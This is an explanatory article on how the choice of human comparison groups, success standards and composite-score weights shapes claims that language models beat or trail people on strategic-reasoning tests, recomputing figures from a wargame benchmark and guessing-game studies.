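# How human baselines and composite scores shape comparisons of language models with people on strategic-reasoning tests

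## What is compared when a model is tested against people on strategy?

Strategic reasoning is the thinking that goes into a choice whose outcome depends on what others choose. Poker players, generals and firms that set prices against a rival all do it. Economists have studied it for decades by paying volunteers to play small games in a laboratory. Researchers now give the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare the results with those of people. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, say this is of practical interest because such models are entering trading, supply chains and negotiation, where a user whose model is the weaker strategist may be exploited.

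The comparison usually ends in a claim about relative performance, for instance that a model matches or exceeds people. That claim depends on the definition of strategy, the standard of success, and several choices about people and scores. Changing almost any of these can reverse the result.

### What counts as strategic reasoning

Kader and Lee define strategic reasoning as choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to the actions of others. *TMGBench* (2024), a set of game tasks for language models, adds an understanding of how one's own choice will change what others do. Wargames and business simulations do not fit either definition neatly, because the player may face a changing crisis or market rather than a single opponent. It is therefore safer to define a "strategic-reasoning test" broadly, as any test in which the best action depends on what other agents will do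 or on how a changing environment will respond.

Researchers disagree more about what counts as evidence of strategic reasoning than about how to word its definition. Chess is a good example, because people, engines and language models all face the same positions. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and divided strategic reasoning into nine stages, including keeping track of the board, generating candidate moves, looking ahead, planning, choosing a move and reflecting on the choice. Most of the studies (63) examined the choice of a move, while far fewer examined the thinking that leads to it, such as planning (17) or generating candidate moves (12).

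A good move is weak evidence that the player planned ahead. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite two experiments that show why. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play at grandmaster level with no explicit search, while Jenner and colleagues looked inside the chess program Leela and found traces of future moves that causally affected its current move. A reader could not distinguish these two ways of playing from a score for move quality. The counts depend on judgment, since no second coder classified the whole set, but the gap of 63 to 17 is large enough that it would probably remain after a recount.

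Some researchers require more than success. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) separates three abilities that successful play can conflate: reproducing how often each move occurs, recognising the strategy behind the moves, and carrying out the rule that links one move to the next. Others assess only behaviour. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) deliberately focus on what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. This second approach is usually the only practical one for comparisons with people, because experimenters seldom have access to the human players' reasoning either, but it supports conclusions only about choices.

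The tests take several forms. In a one-shot game, everybody moves once. In the money request game, for example, two players each ask for a sum between 11 and 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Repeated games let players react to each other over many rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tests models on repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors and Prisoner's Dilemma games under conditions taken from experiments with people. In games with hidden information, such as poker, at least one player lacks some information about the game. *GENSTRAT* (2026) generates new games of this kind at a chosen level of complexity. A wargame question describes a military crisis and asks, for example, how the adversary will respond to a blockade. In a business simulation, the player runs a firm for several rounds, setting prices and budgets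 while a simulated market reacts.

### Equilibrium and levels of thought in a guessing game

One simple game illustrates most of the theory. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.67, and a player has no reason to name anything higher. If all players see this, the target cannot exceed 44.44. If all expect the others to see that too, it cannot exceed 29.63, and so on down to 0. When everyone names 0, a player who alone switches to another number loses. Everyone naming 0 is therefore equilibrium play, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This reasoning assumes that each player reasons correctly, expects the others to do so, and expects them to expect the same of everyone else.

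Level-k reasoning does not make that assumption. A level-0 player picks without strategy, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level 0 and names two thirds of 50, or 33.33. A level-2 player expects level-1 players and names 22.22, a level-3 player names 14.81, and a level-4 player names 9.88. A level-k player names 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows but never reaches it.

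Researchers infer a player's depth of reasoning from their guess, and the result depends partly on the model they choose. In the rival "cognitive hierarchy" model, a player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower types. Kader and Lee give the example of a two-step player who believes that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one. That player expects an average guess of 40 and should guess 26.67, whereas the level-k model predicts 22.22 for a two-step player.

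People's first guesses are usually well above 0. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports four laboratory sessions of the two-thirds game with 15 to 18 players each. The mean first guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Two thirds of that mean is about 24.5, so the level-2 guess was closer than that of any other level. In 1997, three newspapers and magazines ran the contest for their readers and received about 7,900 entries in all. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) reports winning numbers of 13 in Britain, 16.99 in Spain and 14.7 in Germany, so the equilibrium guess lost in all three contests.

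### Three standards of success

Suppose a language model enters such a contest and names 0. Its play is perfect if the standard is the theoretical optimum, but it fails if the standard is winning against actual opponents. If the standard is behaving as people do, the model resembles a minority of the newspaper readers and none of Nagel's laboratory players. Studies that refer only to better or worse strategic reasoning mix these three standards.

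The difference between the first two matters because some people depart from the equilibrium knowingly. Nagel and colleagues drew 50 comments at random from German readers who had worked out the equilibrium. Of these readers, 21 chose a number between 0 and 1, and the other 29 chose a higher number, generally because they did not expect the rest of the country to follow the same reasoning. A score based on distance from the equilibrium would rank the 21 above the 29, although the 29 had understood the same theory and also thought about their opponents.

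Winning isn't a fixed standard either, because the best depth of reasoning depends on how deeply the other players reason. A player who always stopped at level 3 would have missed the German target by 0.11 and the pooled target in Nagel's laboratory by almost 10.

The conflict disappears when there are only two players. The target is then one third of the sum of the two numbers, while their midpoint is one half of the sum, so the lower number wins and 0 can never lose. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses this property to identify people with high strategic ability. Choosing 0 is therefore good evidence of skill in the two-player game, but doubtful evidence when there are more players.

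The third standard, likeness to people, can conflict with the first. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to judge the likely outcome of 121 mostly new board games before any play. The researchers could estimate the outcome under optimal play for 78 of the games. Agreement with those estimates, measured by R² (1 is a perfect fit), was 0.62 for the human judgments, 0.71 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.82 for its successor GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 agreed less well with the human judgments than o3 did. Which model is better depends on whether it is meant to give advice or stand in for human participants. *STEER*, a test of economic rationality by Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024), lets users decide whether to reward a model for being rational or for copying people, biases included.

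Kader and Lee's comparison shows how easily the standards can be confused. They estimated that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took 4.42 steps of reasoning on average in the standard guessing game, against an estimate of 0 for the human data (with an interval from 0 to 1.09). They describe reasoning models as often matching or exceeding human performance, but they measured depth of reasoning. No model played against a person, and whether deeper reasoning would have helped a model win depends on the other players.

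### From raw answers to a headline

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluation of a model as three operations: selecting the items, scoring each answer, and aggregating the scores. A comparison with people also requires choosing the people, setting the conditions for both sides, picking a number to represent the human group, and putting the result into words.

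The choice of test items can by itself decide whether models or people score higher. In Kader and Lee's study, the reasoning models outperformed people in the guessing game, but the order reversed in the money request game, where people averaged just over three steps of reasoning and most of the models fell well short. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The dependence on the choice of game, however, is a feature of the method and not of these particular models.

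A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the test. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Other researchers divide their sample into expertise tiers, such as novice, professional or elite. Expertise matters a lot in the guessing game, where Nagel and colleagues estimated that 55% of a group of economists, game theorists and game-theory students played at or near the equilibrium, compared with 0% of laboratory undergraduates. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for the quality of AI tests, includes an item on whether a reported human score comes from an average or an expert group.

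Even the same person will score differently under different conditions. The newspaper contests gave readers a week or two, and 21 of the German readers reported using that time to run a trial contest among friends, relatives or pupils. About half of these 21 readers chose a number between 12 and 17, which included all three winning numbers, compared with 14% of all entrants. They were no doubt keener than most, but they also had information from these trials that a student with five minutes could not get.

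A model's test conditions are set by its harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools through which it takes the test. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), studies of strategic behaviour have typically given models a bare prompt and no tools, which may understate what a complete system can do. Adding tools raises the opposite worry, that the model will be credited with what the tools contribute. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a person has become more intelligent when handed a calculator. They ask that people and models be given the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

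Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found serious scoring errors in their own earlier work. A limit on reply length had cut some models off before they answered, and the software had silently entered a fixed move for each empty reply, so what looked like a strategy was partly produced by the program. They had also compared models in a bluffing game with the wrong target, an equilibrium rate of 0.340. In an equilibrium of the game as actually played, players bluff two thirds of the time when they hold one of the three lowest values. A model that bluffed on a third of such hands would have nearly matched the old target while bluffing only half as often as this equilibrium requires.

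Many tests then sort their items into categories, each meant to measure one kind of ability, and combine the results. A composite score is one number computed from several categories or outcomes, and a category's weight is how much it counts towards that number. Suppose one player scores 90 at predicting opponents and 50 at coordinating a coalition, while another scores 70 at both. They tie if the two categories have equal weights, but the first player comes out ahead if prediction has more weight. The category profile, which is the list of scores before they are combined, shows how the players differ. It can also reveal a category that measures nothing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed one game from their ratings because both partners always received the same score, which made every match a draw.

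The result also depends on whether a model is compared with the human mean, the median or the best individual, whose score tends to rise as the sample grows. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Averaging across people can also raise the human score, because it cancels some individual error. The human figure of 0.62 in Collins and colleagues' study comes from averages over roughly twenty people per game, so a typical single participant may well have done worse. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of such comparisons in language tests, recommends publishing every individual's answers so that readers can recalculate the human score and see the gap between the best and worst participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting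 standard from another field of AI testing, calls for reporting the statistical uncertainty of the human figure.

Kader and Lee's data support the claim that, in the standard guessing game, o1-preview's answers implied more steps of reasoning than those of the 67 people in Nagel's sessions. The broader claim that reasoning models exceed human performance generalises to other games, other people and other standards of success, and their own results from the money request game already contradict the generalisation to other games.

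## How did one wargame benchmark place models both above and below people?

In Kader and Lee's study, whether models or people ranked higher depended on the game. The ranking on a single test can also depend on which people take it. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and volunteers of several skill levels on questions about wargames. On one part of the test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 15 points more than the lowest human tier and 32 points less than the highest, so its score alone doesn't show whether it did better or worse than "humans".

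The models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and their successors have overtaken them. The study is still useful as an example of method because Yin and colleagues published most of their scores by category, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. Doing so supports some of their claims but not others.

### The questions and the volunteers

A wargame is a simulated battle in which two sides, usually called red and blue, move units across a map under fixed rules. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the same Chinese institute, compared computerised wargames with Go, poker and the video game StarCraft. A wargame player sees only part of the map and must infer what the opponent is doing. A game takes thousands of decisions, compared with about 150 in Go. Dice affect the outcome of every attack, and destroyed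 units do not come back.

The benchmark's questions come from MiaoSuan, a platform on which people and programs fight such battles, with a database of more than 400,000 recorded games. Yin and colleagues drew 1,208 questions from these records and divided them into three sub-tests. The 424 questions on situational awareness show the battlefield and ask, for example, where the units stand relative to one another and which side is stronger. Another 420 test opponent modelling, which means reading an opponent's temperament and predicting their actions. The remaining 364 test policy generation by asking the participant to choose or write a plan of action. The division was meant to help show where a losing player's reasoning failed, which earlier tests in complex games could not do when they recorded only who won, as most did.

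The human participants are about 150 volunteers from professional colleges and universities, divided into three tiers by expertise. The regular tier contains entry-level strategists who know some basic game theory but have little practical experience. The superior tier has experienced players with consistent results across several types of game, and the elite tier includes national-level competitive players and instructors in military strategy.

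These labels change from one sub-test to the next. For situational awareness, Yin and colleagues merge everyone into a single row called "human". For opponent modelling the tiers are general, professional and elite, and for policy generation they are average, expert and elite. These are presumably the same tiers under different names, but Yin and colleagues do not say so. They also do not give the size of any tier or say whether the same people took all three sub-tests.

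The names matter when somebody quotes the result. If the "average humans" are the regular tier, they are beginners at strategy with some relevant education, and a cross-section of the public might score lower. The high tier's scores may reflect more than strategic skill, because national-level players probably know wargame software well, perhaps including MiaoSuan itself. Players who can quickly read its maps and unit symbols have an advantage regardless of their strategy.

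### One model against three tiers

Only the policy-generation sub-test places models both above and below people. Its four categories are types of game. In a non-cooperative game, each side pursues its own ends. In a game of incomplete information, a player lacks some relevant fact, such as the position of enemy units. In a sequential game, earlier moves constrain later ones, and coalition coordination requires several parties to act together. The table gives the published scores, and its last column adds a recalculated score, which is the simple mean of the four categories.

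| Participant | Non-cooperative | Incomplete information | Sequential | Coalition coordination | Reported composite | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite people | 91.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Expert people | 79.2 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 50.6 | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 58.8 | 55.6 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
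| Average people | 42.8 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 35.7 | 33.1 | 30.0 | 31.4 |

Under this scoring procedure, three models from early 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Qwen 2.5 VL, scored higher than average people (beginners) and lower than experts (experienced players) in all four categories of game. No choice of category weights could therefore move them past either group, which makes this the most solid result in the study.

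Gemini 2.5 finished 15 points below regular-level people, so Yin and colleagues go a little too far when they write that AI models showed "clear superiority" over that tier. They attribute the 30-point difference between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to architecture and training, but their experiment does not rule out an unsuitable prompt or a limit on reply length like the one that misled Pechon-Elkins and Chun.

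A single human average would have hidden all of this, and its value would have depended on how many people were recruited from each tier. If the 150 volunteers had formed three equal groups of 50, their pooled mean would be (92.3 + 80.7 + 45.0) / 3, or 72.7, and GPT-4.1 would fall short of "human level" by almost 13 points. With 15 elite players, 15 experts and 120 beginners, the pooled mean would be 53.3 even with the same scores in each tier, and GPT-4.1 would exceed it by almost 7. The single human score for situational awareness, 79.9, is also a pooled figure, and without the size of each tier a reader cannot tell which tier it mostly represents.

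Which category looks like a model's weak point also depends on the choice of tier. Yin and colleagues call coalition coordination the most pronounced deficit because the best model in that category trailed the elite by 33 points, and they conclude that models cannot reason about several interacting parties. The next table subtracts each tier's score from GPT-4.1's score in each category.

| Category | GPT-4.1 minus elite | GPT-4.1 minus expert | GPT-4.1 minus average |
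|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | −33.3 | −21.0 | +15.4 |
| Incomplete information | −30.7 | −19.0 | +16.6 |
| Sequential | −32.7 | −21.9 | +14.7 |
| Coalition coordination | −33.0 | −17.2 | +18.0 |

Compared with the elite, GPT-4.1 trailed by about as much in coalition coordination as in non-cooperative games, where models supposedly do relatively well. Compared with experts, its deficit was smallest in coalition coordination, and compared with average people, its lead was largest there. These results differ because coalition coordination is the elite's best category and the experts' worst. Claude 3.7 does seem to have a specific weakness in coalition coordination, since its score of 50.6 is almost eight points below its next-lowest category score, but this finding concerns only one model.

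Yin and colleagues report that models' accuracy fell from 60–70% on sequences of 50 to 100 steps to 35–40% on whole campaigns of more than 150 steps. They infer that current architectures cannot keep a strategy coherent for long. But people presumably find long campaigns harder too, and the researchers report no human results by campaign length.

### How the answers became scores

Policy generation mixes multiple-choice questions with requests for written plans. Written plans have no ordinary answer key, so Yin and colleagues had a language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, grade the answers of both people and models. It rated five qualities from 1 to 5: factual correctness, logical consistency, adherence to the principles of the game, prediction of outcomes, and clarity and completeness. An original idea could earn one extra point. The software then converted these ratings into a score from 0 to 100,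 using weights that varied with the type and complexity of the task.

Neither the weights nor the conversion formula is public, and the formula affects what a score means. An answer rated 3 for every quality would score 60 if the software divides by the maximum of 5, but 50 if it stretches the scale so that a 1 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 100. GPT-4.1's composite of 60.0 would correspond to an average rating of 3.0 under the first rule and 3.4 under the second, leaving aside bonus points and the multiple-choice questions. This rescaling, called normalisation, changes how large a gap looks but not who ranks higher, as long as everyone is scored the same way.

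The rubric could affect the ranking because it rewards an explained plan, and one of its five qualities, clarity and completeness, concerns the writing itself. Language models easily produce full, orderly prose, while a volunteer with a good plan may write only two lines. This would lower beginners' scores more than those of strategy instructors, who explain such things for a living. Part of GPT-4.1's 15-point lead over the lowest tier may therefore come from better exposition. Testing this would require the individual ratings, so that the scores could be recomputed without the rating for clarity and completeness.

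The system also checks whether an answer complies with ethical guidelines and the platform's rules, and how closely it resembles a reference answer. Elite people did particularly well on compliance. Compliance may be desirable in a plan, but it isn't obviously part of strategic reasoning. The published description is also unclear about how much either check affects the final score.

The grader, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, belongs to the same family as one of the models tested, Qwen 2.5 VL. They may be the same model, since Yin and colleagues do not give the tested model's size. Language models can be biased graders, and one of the works cited in support of the rubric is titled *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*. Any bias towards Qwen 2.5 VL was not enough to put it first, as it came third of four models. However, it beat average people by only 6.1 points, and a bonus of that size for familiar-sounding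 prose would be enough to explain the result.

The grader may also be unable to judge the best answers. A related model scored 51.1 on the benchmark, yet the grader had to judge plans by people who scored 92.3. Judging a plan is often easier than devising one, especially with a reference answer at hand, and the wide gaps between the human tiers' scores suggest that the ratings track expertise to some extent. Still, Yin and colleagues report no comparison between the grader's ratings and those of human experts. Their own institute had used human ratings before. Their 2023 survey describes a test tournament where players and experts rated a wargame program and the top-ranked human player on five abilities, including use of terrain and coordination of forces. Similar ratings for even a hundred of the written plans would have shown how far to trust the automatic scores.

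The human volunteers' written answers may also have drawn on feedback that the models never received. The volunteers saw the scenarios in a slide presentation, played sessions of several rounds in which they observed the consequences of their decisions, and then wrote an analysis of the game. According to the description of the grading process, people and models faced identical scenarios, but the description doesn't mention such sessions for the models.

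### The opposite verdict on reading opponents

On opponent modelling, people scored far higher than the models. The professional tier scored 85.7, the elite 85.5 and the general tier 77.9. The best of the three models, DeepSeek R1, scored 49.1, almost 29 points below the lowest human tier. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 47.9 and DeepSeek V3 45.9.

Yin and colleagues describe this ranking as a clear and consistent hierarchy, although professionals scored slightly higher than the elite. If all 420 questions count equally, each is worth 0.24 points, and the gap is less than one question per person. In policy generation, the elite led the middle tier by 11.6 points. Either reading an opponent's temperament is not what distinguishes elite strategists, or the questions are too easy, or too ambiguous at the top, to show the difference. In both cases, "elite" describes how the researchers recruited the group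 and does not guarantee better performance on every task.

The sub-test has two parts. In attribution, the participant reads part of a player's record and infers whether that player seeks or avoids risk and prefers short-term or long-term rewards. In prediction, the participant is told these traits at the start and picks the action the player is most likely to take next. Each part covers two attitudes to risk and two reward preferences, which makes eight categories in total.

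Under the heading "Human Cognition Significantly Outperforms LLMs Across All Dimensions", Yin and colleagues state that all three human groups consistently beat the models, but their table contains three exceptions. In the attribution of long-term reward preferences, DeepSeek R1 scored 84.0, against 83.3 for professionals and 72.8 for the general tier, and DeepSeek V3 also beat the general tier with 80.0. People scored higher in the other 69 of the 72 comparisons between three models and three human tiers across eight categories. Elsewhere, they describe R1's 84.0 as "close to" the human 83.3, although it is higher.

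R1's score on patient opponents does not show that it recognised them better than professionals did, because a high score in one of two opposite categories can come from a habit of giving one answer. Someone who ignores the evidence and always answers "long-term" would score 100 on opponents who prefer long-term rewards, 0 on the others, and 50 on average. The scores for the two categories therefore have to be read together.

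| Participant | Long-term reward attribution | Short-term reward attribution | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite people | 87.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 |
| Professional people | 83.3 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| General people | 72.8 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.0 | 45.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 | 68.0 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.0 | 41.9 | 61.0 |

If the question was a choice between long-term and short-term, R1 answered "long-term" for 84% of the patient opponents and about 55% of the impatient ones. It could partly tell them apart, but less well than the general tier, and it favoured "long-term". Yin and colleagues similarly suggest that models fall back on a default preference for patient strategies. The sentence about all dimensions is therefore false, but the recalculation supports the broader judgement behind it, that people read these opponents better than the models did, more than the single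 exceptional category would suggest.

R1's scores range from 21.9, for predicting the actions of cautious opponents, to 84.0, while the professional tier's range only from 81.4 to 93.7. Yin and colleagues take such differences as a sign that models lack a unified representation of other minds, but they are comparing one model with a group average, which smooths out the unevenness of individual people's scores. The low scores are informative even without a human baseline. R1's composite of 49.1 suggests it is mediocre but usable at reading opponents, yet a commander who relied on it to anticipate a cautious enemy would be wrong almost four times out of five.

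### Why the two results do not combine

The benchmark tested eleven models, each on only one sub-test, so the results do not show that models of 2025 could plan better than beginners but could not understand an opponent. R1, Qwen3 and V3 answered the questions on opponents, while GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Qwen 2.5 VL and Gemini 2.5 answered those on policy. GPT-4.1 might have beaten the general tier at opponent modelling, and R1 might have lost to beginners at policy generation. The other four models took the situational awareness sub-test, where Doubao-v1 scored highest at 58.2.

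The scales also differ. A score of 45 in opponent modelling presumably means that the participant chose the right option in 45% of cases, whereas in policy generation it is partly a rating of prose. The lowest human tier scored 77.9 in opponent modelling and 45.0 in policy generation. The format could account for much of this 33-point difference, because recognising a good option in a list is usually easier than writing a plan that satisfies five criteria, so the scores don't show that beginners are better at psychology than at planning. The format could also affect people and models unequally, since a fluent writer with poor judgement would lose more on multiple choice than on a written plan.

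The sub-tests also define success differently. Opponent modelling rewards agreement with an answer key, which for the prediction questions means picking the action the key treats as most plausible. Policy generation rewards a well-argued plan, and neither sub-test measures whether the participant would win.

### Recomputing the composites

Yin and colleagues do not publish the category weights behind their composite scores, but the situational awareness composites are consistent with equal weights. The six human category scores (72.1, 81.9, 80.1, 80.9, 78.5 and 85.9) average exactly the reported 79.9, and all four models' composites also match the averages of their category scores.

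When categories differ in size, weighting them equally makes each question in a small category count for more. In situation analysis, the category that asks for an overall assessment of the battle, the models scored 29.2, 12.5, 37.5 and 8.3. These percentages match 7, 3, 9 and 2 correct answers out of 24, so the category most likely had only 24 of the sub-test's 424 questions. If so, those 24 questions determine a sixth of the composite, and each counts more than three times as much as an average question elsewhere. A few changed answers would not erase the human lead in this category (85.9 against 37.5 for the best model), but they could change the order of the models in the composite. GLM-4V finished just ahead of Qwen-VL-Plus, by 27.0 to 26.4, and without situation analysis it would finish behind, by 24.9 to 30.0.

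For the other two sub-tests, plain means do not reproduce the published composites. In opponent modelling, the professionals' plain mean is 86.9 instead of the published 85.7, the elite's is 85.4 instead of 85.5, and the general tier's is 80.0 instead of 77.9. R1's is 48.6 instead of 49.1, and the differences for Qwen3 and V3 are similar or smaller. Unequal weights could produce differences of this size, for instance if categories are weighted by their number of questions. But the human scores that Yin and colleagues quote in the text, 88.7 for the reward categories and 85.2 for the risk categories, are plain means of the professionals' scores, so they seem to have used different averaging methods for the ranking and the discussion.

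The policy generation composites are harder to explain, because no fixed set of category weights can produce them. Claude 3.7's composite is 56.9, and its only lower category score is 50.6 in coalition coordination, so that category must have considerable weight. But coalition coordination is the elite's best category, so giving it more weight raises the elite's composite. Of all the sets of weights that give Claude 3.7 a composite of 56.9, the one that gives the elite the lowest composite puts about 20% on coalition coordination and 80% on sequential games. The elite's composite would then be 92.5, which is still above the published 92.3.

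The varying weights inside the rubric do not explain this, because they determine the score of a single answer and are already included in the category scores. If everyone answered the same questions and each question fell into one category, the composite would be a weighted mean of the category scores, with the same weights for every participant. So perhaps the participants did not all answer the same questions, some questions counted towards the composite but not towards any category, or the table contains an error, but we cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

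None of these recalculations changes any rank in the two sub-tests, but they make the closer comparisons less reliable. With plain means, the professionals' lead over the elite grows from 0.2 to 1.6 points, and Qwen 2.5 VL's lead over average people grows from 6.1 to 9.2 points. Readers would need the weights and some measure of uncertainty to judge whether such leads are real, and both are missing.

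With the categories public, a reader can at least try out other weights. GPT-4.1 leads Claude 3.7 in the published ranking, but Claude 3.7 did better in non-cooperative games, by 61.5 to 58.2. Let *w* be the weight of that category, and split the remainder equally among the other three, where GPT-4.1 averages 61.23 and Claude 3.7 averages 56.53. The composites are then

GPT-4.1: 58.2*w* + 61.23(1 − *w*)

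Claude 3.7: 61.5*w* + 56.53(1 − *w*)

Claude 3.7 comes out ahead when 3.3*w* exceeds 4.7(1 − *w*), or when *w* is greater than 4.7 / 8.0, about 59%. Few people would give one category out of four that much weight without a special interest in such games.

A less artificial change has nearly the same effect. Somebody who wants advice on a conflict without allies could reasonably leave out coalition coordination and weight the other three categories equally. GPT-4.1 would then score 60.23 and Claude 3.7 60.17, which is practically a tie. Almost all of GPT-4.1's lead comes from coalition coordination. Both models stay between beginners and experts under every weighting, so the comparison with people in this sub-test depends far more on the human tiers than on the weights. The weights mainly affect how the models compare with each other.

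### The agent that played whole games

Yin and colleagues also built an agent that plays the wargame itself rather than answering questions about battles, with a model from the Chinese company Zhipu choosing the strategy. It played 16 scenarios against two opponents, labelled "red demo" and "blue demo" in the results table. The win rates are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests ten games against each opponent per scenario.

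The table's average for each scenario hides large differences between the agent's results against its two opponents. In one scenario the agent lost every game against red demo and won every game against blue demo, which gives an average of 0.50, the same as an evenly matched player would get. In four other scenarios the two win rates average 0.45, but they are 0.40 and 0.50 in one and 0.10 and 0.80 in another. A fifth has rates of 0.00 and 0.90, which also average 0.45, though the table lists 0.50. Over all 16 scenarios, the mean win rate is about 0.19 against red demo and 0.63 against blue demo, and the agent did better against blue demo in 14 of them.

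Red demo and blue demo are probably the same program playing different sides, which would explain the difference, though red demo could simply be a stronger program. In *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame*, another study from the institute, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested an agent against a program called DemoAgent, once with DemoAgent as blue and once as red. If the labels mean the same thing here, the Zhipu agent won 19% of its games as blue and 63% as red. The two sides of a wargame are unequal by design, as Yin and colleagues explain in their 2023 survey. In some scenarios, for example, red has weaker forces but better reconnaissance, and blue has more tanks. A win rate of 0.19 could therefore be poor or respectable, depending on how often that side normally wins. Judging it would require the results of DemoAgent against itself, or of people playing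 each side.

Ten games is also a small sample when dice decide so much. A player with a true win rate of 26% still has about a 5% chance of losing ten games in a row, so a rate of 0.00 in a single scenario doesn't mean that the agent could never win it. The means over 160 games per opponent are much more reliable, but each measures play against only one style of opponent. Wargame strategies can beat each other as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, so success against one program is weak evidence of success against another.

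Yin and colleagues conclude from the win rates that language models are at an early stage of strategic reasoning. But no person played these scenarios for comparison, and the agent was preliminary. It did not yet connect the modules for situational awareness and opponent modelling, and hand-written rules turned its strategies into moves. The agent of Wang and colleagues had a more elaborate harness, with a memory, communication between groups of units, and a step in which the model reviewed lost games. It beat DemoAgent in 90% of games as red and 98% as blue. Without communication between groups, those rates fell to 84% and 90%, and the overall win rate against three programs fell from 81% to 74%. The scenarios differed, so the two agents are not strictly comparable, but the Zhipu agent's low win rates probably reflect its software as much as the model inside it.

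## What changes when students are replaced by professionals in guessing games?

In the wargame benchmark, the choice of human tier mattered more than the weights, but Yin and colleagues published little about who was in each tier. The players in guessing games are much better documented. Economists have run these games with students, conference audiences and newspaper readers since the 1990s, and in 2025 several research groups compared language models with those older results. As with the wargame benchmark, the models (from 2024 and 2025) only illustrate the method.

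Expertise has to be relevant to make a difference. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* describes a guessing contest held in 2009 (economists call this kind of game a "beauty contest"). The average guess among the roughly 6,000 chess players was 32.2, not far below the 36.73 average among Nagel's laboratory students.

### Two players and one best answer

With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose. If the multiplier is two thirds and the guesses are 20 and 60, for example, the target is 26.67 and 20 wins. The same holds for any multiplier below 1. Game theorists call 0 the dominant choice because no other number does better, whatever the opponent guesses.

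In a larger group, a player who names 20 may have found the equilibrium but doubted that the others would. With two players, such doubt is no reason to avoid 0, because 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), in *The two-person beauty contest*, found that a large majority of players still did not choose 0, even in a sophisticated group. The students were 132 first-years in Barcelona without training in game theory. According to Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, 13 of them chose 0 and 28 chose a number above 50. The "professionals" were people attending conferences on decision-making in economics and psychology, not managers or traders.

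In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had four models play 25 rounds each and compared them with these two groups. They converted each mean guess into a depth of reasoning with the level-k formula, 50 × (2/3)^k.

| Player | Mean guess | Depth implied by the mean | Share choosing 0 |
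|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.57 | 0.84 | 9.85% |
| Professionals | 27.73 | 1.45 | 36.02% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.92 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 | 0% |

The professionals' mean of 27.73 is probably a misprint for 21.73, which another 2025 study gives for the same people. A later paper by Trencsenyi et al. reports a mean of 29.05 for both groups together. With 132 students and 130 professionals, a professional mean of 21.73 would give a joint mean of 28.7, while 27.73 would give 31.7, which is further from the reported figure. The 36.02% is also slightly off, because no whole number of people out of 130 produces it. Other reports of the data put the share at 37% or 38%.

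Correcting the professionals' mean from 27.73 to 21.73 changes how the models rank against them. All four models had lower averages than the students. Three also had lower averages than the uncorrected professional mean, but only GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o are below the corrected one. The correction also raises the professionals' implied depth from 1.45 to 2.06, so the model closest to them is Sonnet, not Haiku as Trencsenyi and colleagues concluded.

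### Why the mean and the share of zeros disagree

GPT-4o was far ahead of the professionals when judged by its mean, but it made the best choice less often than even the students because it never chose 0.

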